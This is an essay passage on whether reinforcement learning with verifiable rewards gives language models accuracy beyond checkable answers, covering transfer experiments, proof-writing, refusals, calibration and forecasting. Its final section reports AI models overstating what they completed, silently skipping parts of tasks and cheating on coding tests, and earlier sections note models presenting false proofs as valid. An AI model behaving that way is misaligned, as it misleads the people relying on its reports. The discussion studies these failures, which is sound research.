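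Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published models and found that most of those that improved in mathematics did not improve elsewhere. Models that learned from rewards did better than those that learned by imitation. To find out why, they compared the activations and token probabilities of their own models before and after training. RLVR changed both less than imitation did. This explains well why RLVR did not damage accuracy in other subjects, since a network that changes little keeps most of what it had learned, but it doesn't explain why accuracy in science rose by 15 points.

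The models in the two studies differed in prior training as well as size. Hu and colleagues mostly started with models that could already follow instructions, whereas Huan and colleagues started with a base model, which still had to learn how to answer questions. Some of the additional transfer in Huan and colleagues' study may therefore consist of skills that the smaller models already had.

### Changing the questions and the rewards separately

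Developers usually use RLVR with mathematics problems and preference rewards with conversation, so comparing the two can't show whether the questions or the rewards made the difference. Yin and colleagues varied the questions and rewards separately. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions from competition mathematics, a collection covering many subjects, or ordinary chat. A verifier or a reward model scored the replies, but only the reward model could score chat, which has no reference answers.

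The clearest stand-in result is in programming. The mathematics problems included almost no programming, yet RLVR on them raised the HumanEval score from 58.5% to 82.9%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science, was 43.4% both before and after, although the 14-billion-parameter model had improved substantially on it. With 198 questions, the benchmark has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

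Yin and colleagues also tested conversation. AlpacaEval gives the share of requests on which a judge prefers the model's reply to one from an older OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard works similarly with harder requests. In both cases the judge was another language model. RLVR on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, and preference rewards on chat raised it to 61.2. The share of the larger gain that RLVR achieved was therefore

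(29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3) = 25.6 / 56.9 ≈ 45%

The same calculation gives about 71% for Arena-Hard. For the other two models that Yin and colleagues trained, the shares are lower:

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | RLVR on mathematics | Preference rewards on chat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
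| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

The Llama model could already hold a conversation before RLVR on mathematics, and the training improved its conversation very little. The Qwen models still had to learn this skill. On Arena-Hard, the smaller Qwen model reached the length limit in 25.6% of its replies before RLVR and 3.2% after, and a judge will prefer replies that finish.

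These percentages measure how often the judge preferred a model's replies. They don't measure accuracy, because nobody established which replies were true. When Yin and colleagues gave the same replies to a different judge, the AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for the model trained on mathematics and from 61.2 to 21.9 for the model trained on chat, although the replies were no less accurate than before. The chat model still scored higher, so the advantage of preference rewards did not depend on one judge's preferences.

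*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) supports the finding that rewards for checkable answers do little to improve conversation. In its experiments, models trained to reason at length only on checkable subjects did poorly in general chat. Models trained to reason before replying to ordinary requests, with a reward model scoring the replies, scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat benchmarks than models given standard preference training, and 1 to 3 points higher on tasks such as creative writing and general knowledge.

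Transfer from chat to mathematics is better evidence about accuracy than transfer the other way. Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model scored 79.2% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 79.8% scored by the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. Only 4.4% of the chat requests were about mathematics, and the reward model never saw a reference answer. As with the placebo rewards, most of this improvement did not require rewarding correct answers. The reward model may have learned to recognise good reasoning, or almost any suitable training may bring out what the base model could already do.

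### When a model stops using a good method

A model can learn a sound method in training and then fail to use it on new questions. Pang and Wang (2026) showed this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* with puzzles about strings of digits. Each puzzle gives the model a short program and its output, and the model has to find inputs that would produce that output.

Suppose the program replaces each digit of its input with the remainder after division by five, and the output is 20413. The first digit of the input must have been 2 or 7, the second 0 or 5, and so on. Working this out digit by digit, which Pang and Wang call derivation, takes five steps. Guessing whole strings, which they call enumeration, is harder because only 32 of the 100,000 possible inputs are correct, or one in 3,125. With ten digits, derivation takes ten steps, but only about one guess in ten million is correct.

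Pang and Wang used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a seven-billion-parameter model on puzzles that each asked for two answers. On new programs of the same kind, the model used derivation 85% of the time and was about 90% accurate. It remained over 80% accurate when the puzzles asked for more answers. But it used derivation less than 50% of the time in the three harder tests, two of which had longer outputs. In the hardest test, the inputs and outputs had different lengths, and accuracy fell to 6%. Most failures occurred because the model listed possibilities until its reply reached the length limit.

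The model still had the parameters that had produced sound derivations in training, but the new puzzles often failed to trigger that method. Pang and Wang also found that the model's activations showed signs of its choice of method before it had written any reasoning, which suggests that its method was sometimes fixed before it analyzed the program.

Mixing in puzzles with only one correct answer largely solved the problem. It nearly doubled the use of derivation in the hard tests and greatly improved accuracy. In a five-digit puzzle with one answer, a random guess is right once in 100,000 attempts, so nearly all of the rewards go to derivation. The hard tests required several answers, so the added puzzles were less like them than the original puzzles were. Using three one-answer puzzles for every original puzzle produced more derivation than an equal mixture but lower accuracy, because the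 model made more mistakes in carrying out the method.

The improvement may extend to ordinary mathematics. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 35.1% for the starting model, 35.9% after training on the original puzzles and 39.8% after training on the equal mixture. However, most of the increase to 39.8% comes from three competitions with 100 problems in total, where the model solved nine more than before training.

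Someone who reads the model's working can tell which method it used without knowing the right answer. They can do this for the glacier question too, although a suitable method can still start from a bad estimate of future warming.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, studied transfer between three kinds of question about cause and effect. A simple example of each is:

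- Association: the pavement is wet, so how likely is it that it rained?
- Intervention: if someone hoses the pavement, how likely is it that it rained?
- Counterfactual: the pavement was wet, but would it have been wet if it had not rained?

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on one kind of question and tested them on all three kinds. Each question described ten linked variables with all their probabilities, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the true probability. They compared RLVR, which lets a model write out its working, with training the model to give the reference answer directly.

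RLVR did better on kinds of question left out of training for the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but not for the one with 3 billion. Before training, the smallest model tried to work through the calculation but rarely succeeded, and afterwards it mostly gave an answer without working through it. In the larger models, RLVR reduced mistakes such as confusing an intervention with an observation. The gap between trained and untrained kinds of question was generally smaller in larger models.

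Part of RLVR's advantage may come from writing out the reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model that was only prompted to reason did better than one of the same size trained to answer directly. The three kinds of question also share much of their arithmetic, so this transfer is between much more similar subjects than algebra and glaciers.

### What seems to predict transfer

Similar reasoning is the most plausible predictor, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. Hu and colleagues tried to measure it. They had one language model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and another label each step of the solutions, for example as planning, carrying out a step or checking. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in two subjects, using the Jeffreys divergence:

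J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of steps of type i in the two subjects. If the steps were 50% planning and 50% execution in one subject, and 70% and 30% in the other, J would be about 0.17. The measured values were 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge.

The low value for mathematics and programming fits the transfer between them. But J is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge helped with mathematics but not the other way around. The labels are also crude, since a good glacier forecast and a bad one could contain the same number of planning and checking steps. Still, J can be calculated for uncheckable questions, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

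Initial competence also matters. RLVR did little for the smallest of the causal-reasoning models, which could hardly do the calculations before training. This fits the view of Yue and colleagues that RLVR rarely takes a model beyond what its base model could do. Larger models usually start out more competent, which may be why they gave the more encouraging results. Hu and colleagues found no benefit from size, but they compared only a few families of published models, whose versions sometimes differed in more than size. Initial competence does little to predict accuracy on the glacier question, because measuring it would require the answers.

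Training on more subjects helps less than one might expect. When Hu and colleagues trained their small model on equal parts of mathematics, programming and knowledge, it gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 in knowledge. Yin and colleagues compared their model, trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, with another group's model, trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects. The second model scored higher in science (50.0% against 43.4% on GPQA-Diamond), but slightly lower on MATH-500 and about the same in conversation. Pang and Wang found that added variety or difficulty did not by itself explain the improvement from their one-answer puzzles. It seems to matter more whether the added questions make a poor method fail.

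These predictors all come from a few experiments, and most of the models are small and old by current standards. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), which tested RLVR on two kinds of puzzle, warns that its conclusions may not hold for other tasks or models, and that models can score better by using superficial tricks. Only the developers of a large commercial model could repeat its training with one subject left out, and doing so would be very expensive.

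### Every stand-in had an answer key

The researchers could use medicine, law and programming as stand-ins only because somebody knew the answers. To apply their results to the glacier, we have to make another projection, from checkable subjects to uncheckable questions.

If a model were accurate in every subject with an answer key, whether or not it was trained on that subject, but merely plausible in the rest, it would pass every stand-in test as easily as a model that was accurate in all subjects. Testing 200 subjects instead of 20 would not help researchers distinguish the two.

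Results from such tests could still make it less likely overall that a model is accurate only on questions people can check. If rewarding a model in some subjects regularly improved its accuracy in unrewarded ones, the limited coverage of the rewards would be a weaker reason to doubt its answer about the glacier, and anyone who still doubted that answer would need another reason.

There are other reasons why higher scores on medical or legal tests may not mean more accurate forecasts. The answers to a medical examination, or the facts that determine them, appear many times in the text that a model learns to predict, so RLVR on mathematics may only help the model use what it has already read, whereas no text records the state of the glacier in 2060. Developers may also compare versions of a model on medical and legal benchmarks before deciding which to release, so those subjects can influence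 the final model even if they never earned a reward. And where preference training covers forecasts, it may have rewarded persuasive answers, which would not show up in a multiple-choice test.

Radiocarbon dating was also used beyond the range on which it had been tested. Living things absorb a little radioactive carbon-14 from the air, directly or through their food, and it decays at a known rate after they die. In 1949 James Arnold and Willard Libby tested the method on wood of known age, including pieces from Egyptian tombs about 4,600 years old, and the results agreed fairly well. Archaeologists then used it on much older remains, with good reason, because carbon-14 decays in the same way in all of them. But the method also assumed that the air had always contained the same proportion of carbon-14. In the 1960s, scientists dated wood by counting the rings of very old trees and found that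 radiocarbon made samples from around 5000 BC seem several centuries too young.

The Egyptian wood was a good test of the method's treatment of decay, but it was too recent to reveal the full error in the assumption about the air. The tree rings revealed that error because they provided older samples of known age. Forecasts can similarly extend the range of stand-in questions for a model, since some come due every year. Researchers could measure how quickly a model's accuracy declines as forecasts go from one year to ten years ahead, then use this to estimate its accuracy about 2060, provided that the decline continues at a similar rate. They have no comparable series of tests between questions about medicine and questions about what an octopus feels.

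## Whether accuracy extends beyond the final answer that was checked

RLVR leaves a lot unchecked even in the subjects where it rewards correct answers. When a model solves a competition problem, the verifier only compares its final number with the answer key. It doesn't check whether the working is sound, whether the problem had an answer, or whether the model's stated confidence was justified. People can assess these things in other ways, so each can be used as a stand-in for questions nobody can check, with the subject kept the same as in training and only the check missing.

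### Right answers and bad proofs

By early 2025, leading models did about as well as top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which American students can enter by doing well on the AIME, requires full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of USAMO 2025. Each model tried each problem four times and was told to include every step because human judges would grade the proof. Two experts marked each attempt out of 7, for a maximum of 42 over the six problems.

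The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 attempts earned full marks. Yet almost every response presented the problem as solved. The exceptions included two in which o3 wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

Some of the mistakes look like habits that final-answer rewards would encourage. Models often checked a pattern for a few small numbers and then asserted it for all numbers, which is a good way to find an answer but doesn't prove it. One problem asked for all the whole numbers with a certain property. QwQ, a model from Alibaba, correctly worked out that these were the even numbers, but then gave "2" as its final answer, in the kind of box that training programs check for a result. Petrov and colleagues attribute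 this to its training, which is plausible, but they did not compare QwQ with a version trained without final-answer rewards.

USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the low scores don't isolate the effect of the missing check. IMO-Bench, a collection of olympiad problems from Google DeepMind, allows a better comparison because one part asks for final answers and another for proofs. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, report results on both parts for six models of similar size, including their own SU-01:

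| Model | Final answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 80.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78.0% | 23.1% |
| SU-01 | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 74.0% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| P1-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 20.0% |

Qwen3.6 and SU-01 differ by half a point on final answers and by more than 34 points on proofs. Problem difficulty can't easily explain the larger gap on proofs, since both models were tested on the same two sets of problems. The two models with the highest proof scores, SU-01 and Nemotron-Cascade-2, both had proofs in their training data.

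### What raised the proof scores

Models now write much better proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on USAMO 2026. The paper gives a score of just below 5% for the best model released before the 2025 contest, but Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, among the models available before the problems became public.

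If developers had achieved this while rewarding only final answers, it would be good evidence that accuracy extends beyond what a verifier checks. Most developers of leading models haven't published their training methods. Several research teams have, and they rewarded proofs directly.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a reward for proofs because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many theorems have no final number to check. They first asked mathematicians to mark proofs written by a model. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors got 0.5 and a fatally flawed one got 0. Then they trained a verifier to predict these marks:

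reward for the verifier = 1 − |predicted mark − expert's mark|

This verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark while inventing the faults it reported. The researchers therefore trained a second model to judge whether the verifier's reported faults were real. Once they included that judgement in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. They then used the improved verifier to reward a model for writing proofs.

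The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier that supplied the rewards. The model needed a great deal of computing, starting each problem with 64 draft proofs and 64 reviews of each, then revising the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

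Rewarding proofs can produce good proofs, but that doesn't show whether rewarding final answers would have done so too. The training of SU-01 is more informative because Li and colleagues measured the model's skill at both final answers and proofs after each stage. They started with P1-30B-A3B, which was already good at final answers, and trained it to imitate 338,000 worked examples that included many careful proofs and corrections. They then used RLVR on about 9,000 problems with checkable answers. In the last stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each full solution and rewarded it only if the reasoning was valid and complete.

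| Stage completed | Final answers | Easier proofs | Harder proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitation of worked examples | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Rewards for final answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Rewards for proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |

The two sets of proofs have 30 problems each, so the combined score is a plain average, which rose from 20.0% to 57.6%. Imitation added 16.2 points, rewards for final answers 14.8, and rewards for proofs 6.7. Rewarding final answers thus improved proofs that no verifier had checked, and did so by more than the later rewards for proofs. This fits the argument of Wen and colleagues that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common. On the harder set, however, rewards for proofs added more (12.9 points) than rewards for final answers (10.4).

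These figures are the best evidence in this section that accuracy can extend beyond what was checked, but they need careful interpretation. The starting model was strong on final answers and still wrote poor proofs, so skill at answers had not been enough to produce good proofs. The worked examples came from a DeepSeek model whose own training had included rewards for proofs, so a check on proofs had influenced SU-01 before anyone rewarded its final answers. The last stage added new problems and practice at repairing failed proofs along with the new reward, and Li and colleagues did not run a version that spent the same effort on more RLVR.

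Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, followed a similar plan with a model of only four billion parameters. It imitated 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then earned rewards for proofs that another model marked from 0 to 7. It scored 68% on the final-answer part of IMO-Bench and 40% on the proofs. Qwen3.6, with nearly nine times as many parameters, did better on the answers and much worse on the proofs, although the two teams may not have graded proofs in the same way. (Automatic grading can be fairly reliable here. According to *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the marks from IMO-Bench's own grading program have a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with human marks.)

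Proofs can also improve when a model's answers are already nearly all correct. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes rewarding the individual steps of a model's reasoning about logic problems, using a formal verifier to check them. Qwen3-8B already answered nearly all of these problems correctly. With this method, it scored 1.4 and 5.1 points higher on two measures of whether its steps were valid than with the best rival methods, and its answers were about as accurate.

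*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports a similar result for a model trained to mark proofs. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at judging whether a proof was correct. On problems with a final answer, though, it didn't improve the model's precision, which is the share of the solutions it accepted that had the right answer.

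These results suggest that a model's proofs improve most when training includes proofs, and that rewards for answers help once the model has learned to write them. Researchers could check proofs as well as answers because an expert can find a gap in a proof by reading it. A glaciologist can find bad reasoning in a forecast for 2060 the same way, but a forecast with no visible mistake can still be wrong.

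### Problems without a solution

If every problem in training has a proof, a model gains nothing by saying that it can't find one. The researchers behind MathArena test whether models will say so with a benchmark called BrokenArXiv. They take 87 statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, alter each one so that it is false, for example by reversing an implication, and ask a model to prove it. The model passes if it points out that the statement is false or admits that it has no proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives these results for models available in May 2026:

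| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | Declined to prove a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote almost perfect proofs of true statements but claimed to prove false ones 62% of the time. Its skill at proofs didn't make it equally likely to admit failure. It may partly have been following instructions, because a request for a proof implies that one exists. The false statements also come from research papers, so they may be harder to recognize as false than an olympiad problem would be. GPT-5.5 did far better than the other models, so the fault is not inevitable, but the results don't show how its developers reduced it.

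In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how RLVR itself affects refusals. They used an OpenAI model to turn competition problems into ones without a definite answer, usually by removing a fact or making it vague. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. These facts determine the erased number. Without the words "starting with 1", several answers are possible. After ordinary RLVR, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

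The researchers trained four models for 200 steps on about 40,000 problems, telling them each time to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. All four refused much less often after ordinary RLVR, with falls of more than 80% in some cases. In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing those. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused after each kind of training:

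| Model | Altered competition problems, ordinary RLVR | With 10% unanswerable | Factual questions without answers, ordinary RLVR | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

A little arithmetic shows why so few unanswerable problems can matter so much. Suppose that after reading a problem, a model gives a probability u that the problem has no answer, and would solve it with probability p if it has one. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u) × p, so refusing pays when

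u > p / (1 + p)

For a problem the model would solve 70% of the time if it had an answer, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when u, the probability that it has no answer, is above 41%. When every training problem has an answer, u is always zero and refusing never increases the expected reward. With the new problems, looking for missing information can increase the model's reward.

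The factual questions are particularly relevant because the training contained only mathematics. One of them asks where all aliens are located, which nobody can check. After being rewarded for declining defective mathematics problems, three of the four models also learned to decline most such questions, so a good habit clearly spread to questions that earned no reward. The smallest model learned little of it.

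The tests of whether the models still answered answerable questions all used mathematics. Accuracy on them mostly fell by less than five points, though it fell by up to ten on a set of 40 contest problems. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on the aliens test, so that test can't show whether the models could tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones. The reward also still gave nothing for refusing a problem that had an answer, however hard it was, so the models learned only to notice defective questions. The question about the glacier is not defective, and the right response to it is to express uncertainty about a definite fact.

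### False claims about facts

Rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics could also affect how often it gets ordinary facts wrong. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models, with one ordinary model and one trained to reason at length in each pair. The reasoning models did much worse on three benchmarks that measure false claims.

Only two of the six pairs, DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ, bear directly on rewards. The reasoning models in the other four pairs had learned by imitating R1's output, which may be enough to make a model less truthful about facts. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, RLVR on mathematics made a model slightly better at recognising invented claims, whereas imitation made it far worse. The evidence that rewarding correct answers makes models less truthful about facts is therefore weaker than the six-out-of-six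 result suggests.

Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. They suspect that the reward is responsible, since it ignores the steps, and they offer a mathematical argument. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of its training signal is proportional to p(1 − p). They call this extremely high when p is small, but what is high is the variance relative to the square of the average signal:

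relative variance = (1 − p) / p

This is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%, so learning from rare successes is erratic. They add that a model certain of a wrong answer never receives a reward, so training doesn't move it away from that answer. Both points help explain why RLVR may leave a false belief in place, but not why it would create new ones.

Li and Ng address this by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. Another model compares each sentence of the reasoning with reference texts and scores it 1 if the texts support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average score is added to the reward for the answer. For example, if a correct answer receives 1 and its reasoning has two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted, the total reward is 1 + 1/4, or 1.25. They report that this reduced false claims and improved mathematical reasoning.

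In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule. A program checks the model's reply against documents from the web, and the reply scores 0 if the program finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't. On short factual questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. In longer replies, the share of false claims fell by 39%. The model didn't get worse at mathematics or programming.

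After training, the model said "I don't know" to many questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It had not learned many new facts, and when the researchers made it give its best guess on every question, it was about as accurate as before. Saying "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it earns full reward, just as a correct answer does. A penalty for moving too far from the original model kept it from giving that reply to every question.

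This reward would give 1 to a statement that the glacier will disappear in 2043, whether or not it is true, because no document can contradict it yet. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing requests whose answers contain verifiable facts and discarding those with fewer than three relevant documents. Their model may have learned to be cautious in general, or only about claims that web documents could contradict.

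Models can also learn to check their own facts without any reward. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models on examples in which the model answers a trivia question, asks itself a related question, answers that, and then answers the original again. It declines to reply if its two answers to the original question disagree. With one version of this training, Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 9.7% of all responses, while its correct ones fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. Training on one trivia dataset also helped on others. The method can catch mistakes that change between attempts, but not a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

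### Rewarding stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A calibrated model can be wrong often and still be useful, because people know how much weight to give each answer.

A verifier that gives only 1 or 0 does nothing to encourage this, because an answer earns the same whether the model presents it as certain or as a hunch. It also favours guessing over admitting ignorance. One way to discourage guesses is to subtract a penalty c for each wrong answer. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the average reward for giving it is then p − (1 − p) × c, which is better than nothing only if

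p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

The penalty teaches a model when to keep quiet, but not how confident to be when it speaks. For that, the reward has to include the confidence itself. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 that weather forecasts should lose marks according to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Let q be the model's stated confidence, and let C be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then the reward could be

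reward = C − (q − C)²

and its average works out as

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model scores highest on average when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the chance that its answer is right. If its best answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.40. When q equals p, the average score is p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. A model therefore can't gain by giving a bad answer and correctly saying that it is bad, which would score about zero.

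DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained with a reward for self-assessment, though of a cruder kind. Before this part of the training, the model tended to mark its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults. The researchers then had it mark each of its proofs. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's real mark plus 0.24 times the accuracy of its own marking, provided that it gave good reasons. For a flawed proof, the reward was 0.24 if the model marked it as flawed and 0 if it marked it as complete. For a complete proof, the reward was 1 if the model marked it as complete and 0.76 if it marked it as flawed. Marking a proof as complete therefore gave the higher expected reward only if the proof was more than 50% likely to be complete.

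After this training, when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, which the models that took USAMO 2025 almost never did. But this reward doesn't train the model to report degrees of confidence, because it uses the absolute difference between the two marks, not the squared difference. A model that is 70% sure of a proof maximizes its expected reward by calling it complete, just as it would if it were 99% sure.

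Even perfect calibration would not settle how far to trust the answer about the glacier. Researchers can measure calibration only on questions with known answers, and, like accuracy, it may not carry over to questions nobody can check. If a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 1,000 algebra problems and 900 are right, we know how often to expect such answers to be right in algebra. When it assigns 90% to its answer about the glacier, the figure may come from a sound estimate of the uncertainty in snowfall and emissions, or from the confident tone of articles in its training data.

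### Forecasts that come due

Forecasts can test both accuracy and calibration on questions that nobody could check when the model answered. To find out whether RLVR improves either, researchers need a copy of the model from before the training and one from after it. They ask both the same questions, record the answers and wait for the outcomes. After the questions are set, neither copy may have internet access or train on newer text, because it could then repeat a known result instead of forecasting it.

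Such a test needs many questions. Suppose the copies answer 500 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 100 of them. If the trained copy is right on 60 of those and the original on 40, the trained copy is ahead by four percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two points in either direction, so the result would be only suggestive. Scoring probabilities by Brier's method gets more information from each question, because it penalizes a confident error more than a narrow one.

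A model can get good results by repeating forecasts that newspapers, betting markets and experts have published. Such a model would do much worse on a question that nobody else had studied. Researchers can look for this by comparing the model's forecasts with those available at the time, and by including questions on which no one had published anything.

Developers can also train a model on forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, because a program can check the model's answers against those outcomes. Rewards would then cover questions about the near future, so success on new questions of this kind would no longer show that accuracy extends beyond what the rewards cover. The rewards still wouldn't cover a forecast for 2060.

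### Unfinished work that looks finished

People who use models for long tasks also find work that looks right but isn't. Ryan Greenblatt described this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The models he used, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. He saw this mainly on tasks that were large, difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

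In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the experiments in a published paper and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When he asked such a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the original claim. Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but reviewers sometimes accepted misleading reports, and runs in which the model cheated could look better than honest runs while achieving less.

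Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training in which graders rewarded work that only seemed good. This would be check-limited accuracy in practice, with honest results where a test would expose failure and impressive-looking results elsewhere. But his post describes his experience, not an experiment. He had no access to the training, he chose unusually demanding tasks, and he says it is often unclear whether a failure reflects the model's aims or its abilities.

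Difficulty is the most obvious rival explanation, because the hardest tasks to check are often also the hardest to do. A model may overstate what it has done whenever it fails, and fail more often on those tasks. The tests that Bowkis and colleagues cite lend this some support, because models cheated on impossible coding tasks even though programs can check code. Length may also matter. Opus 4.5 often said it was finished just before it ran out of room for more text, and Greenblatt suggests training may have penalised long replies or cut them off. The problem was less severe in Opus 4.6.

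His predictions partly separate the two explanations. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but that something similar will very likely persist where experts disagree and no program can help. Researchers could test this sooner by assembling tasks that people find equally difficult, half of which come with an automatic check, and comparing the model's reports with what it did. If models exaggerate only because the work is hard, they should do so about as often in both halves.
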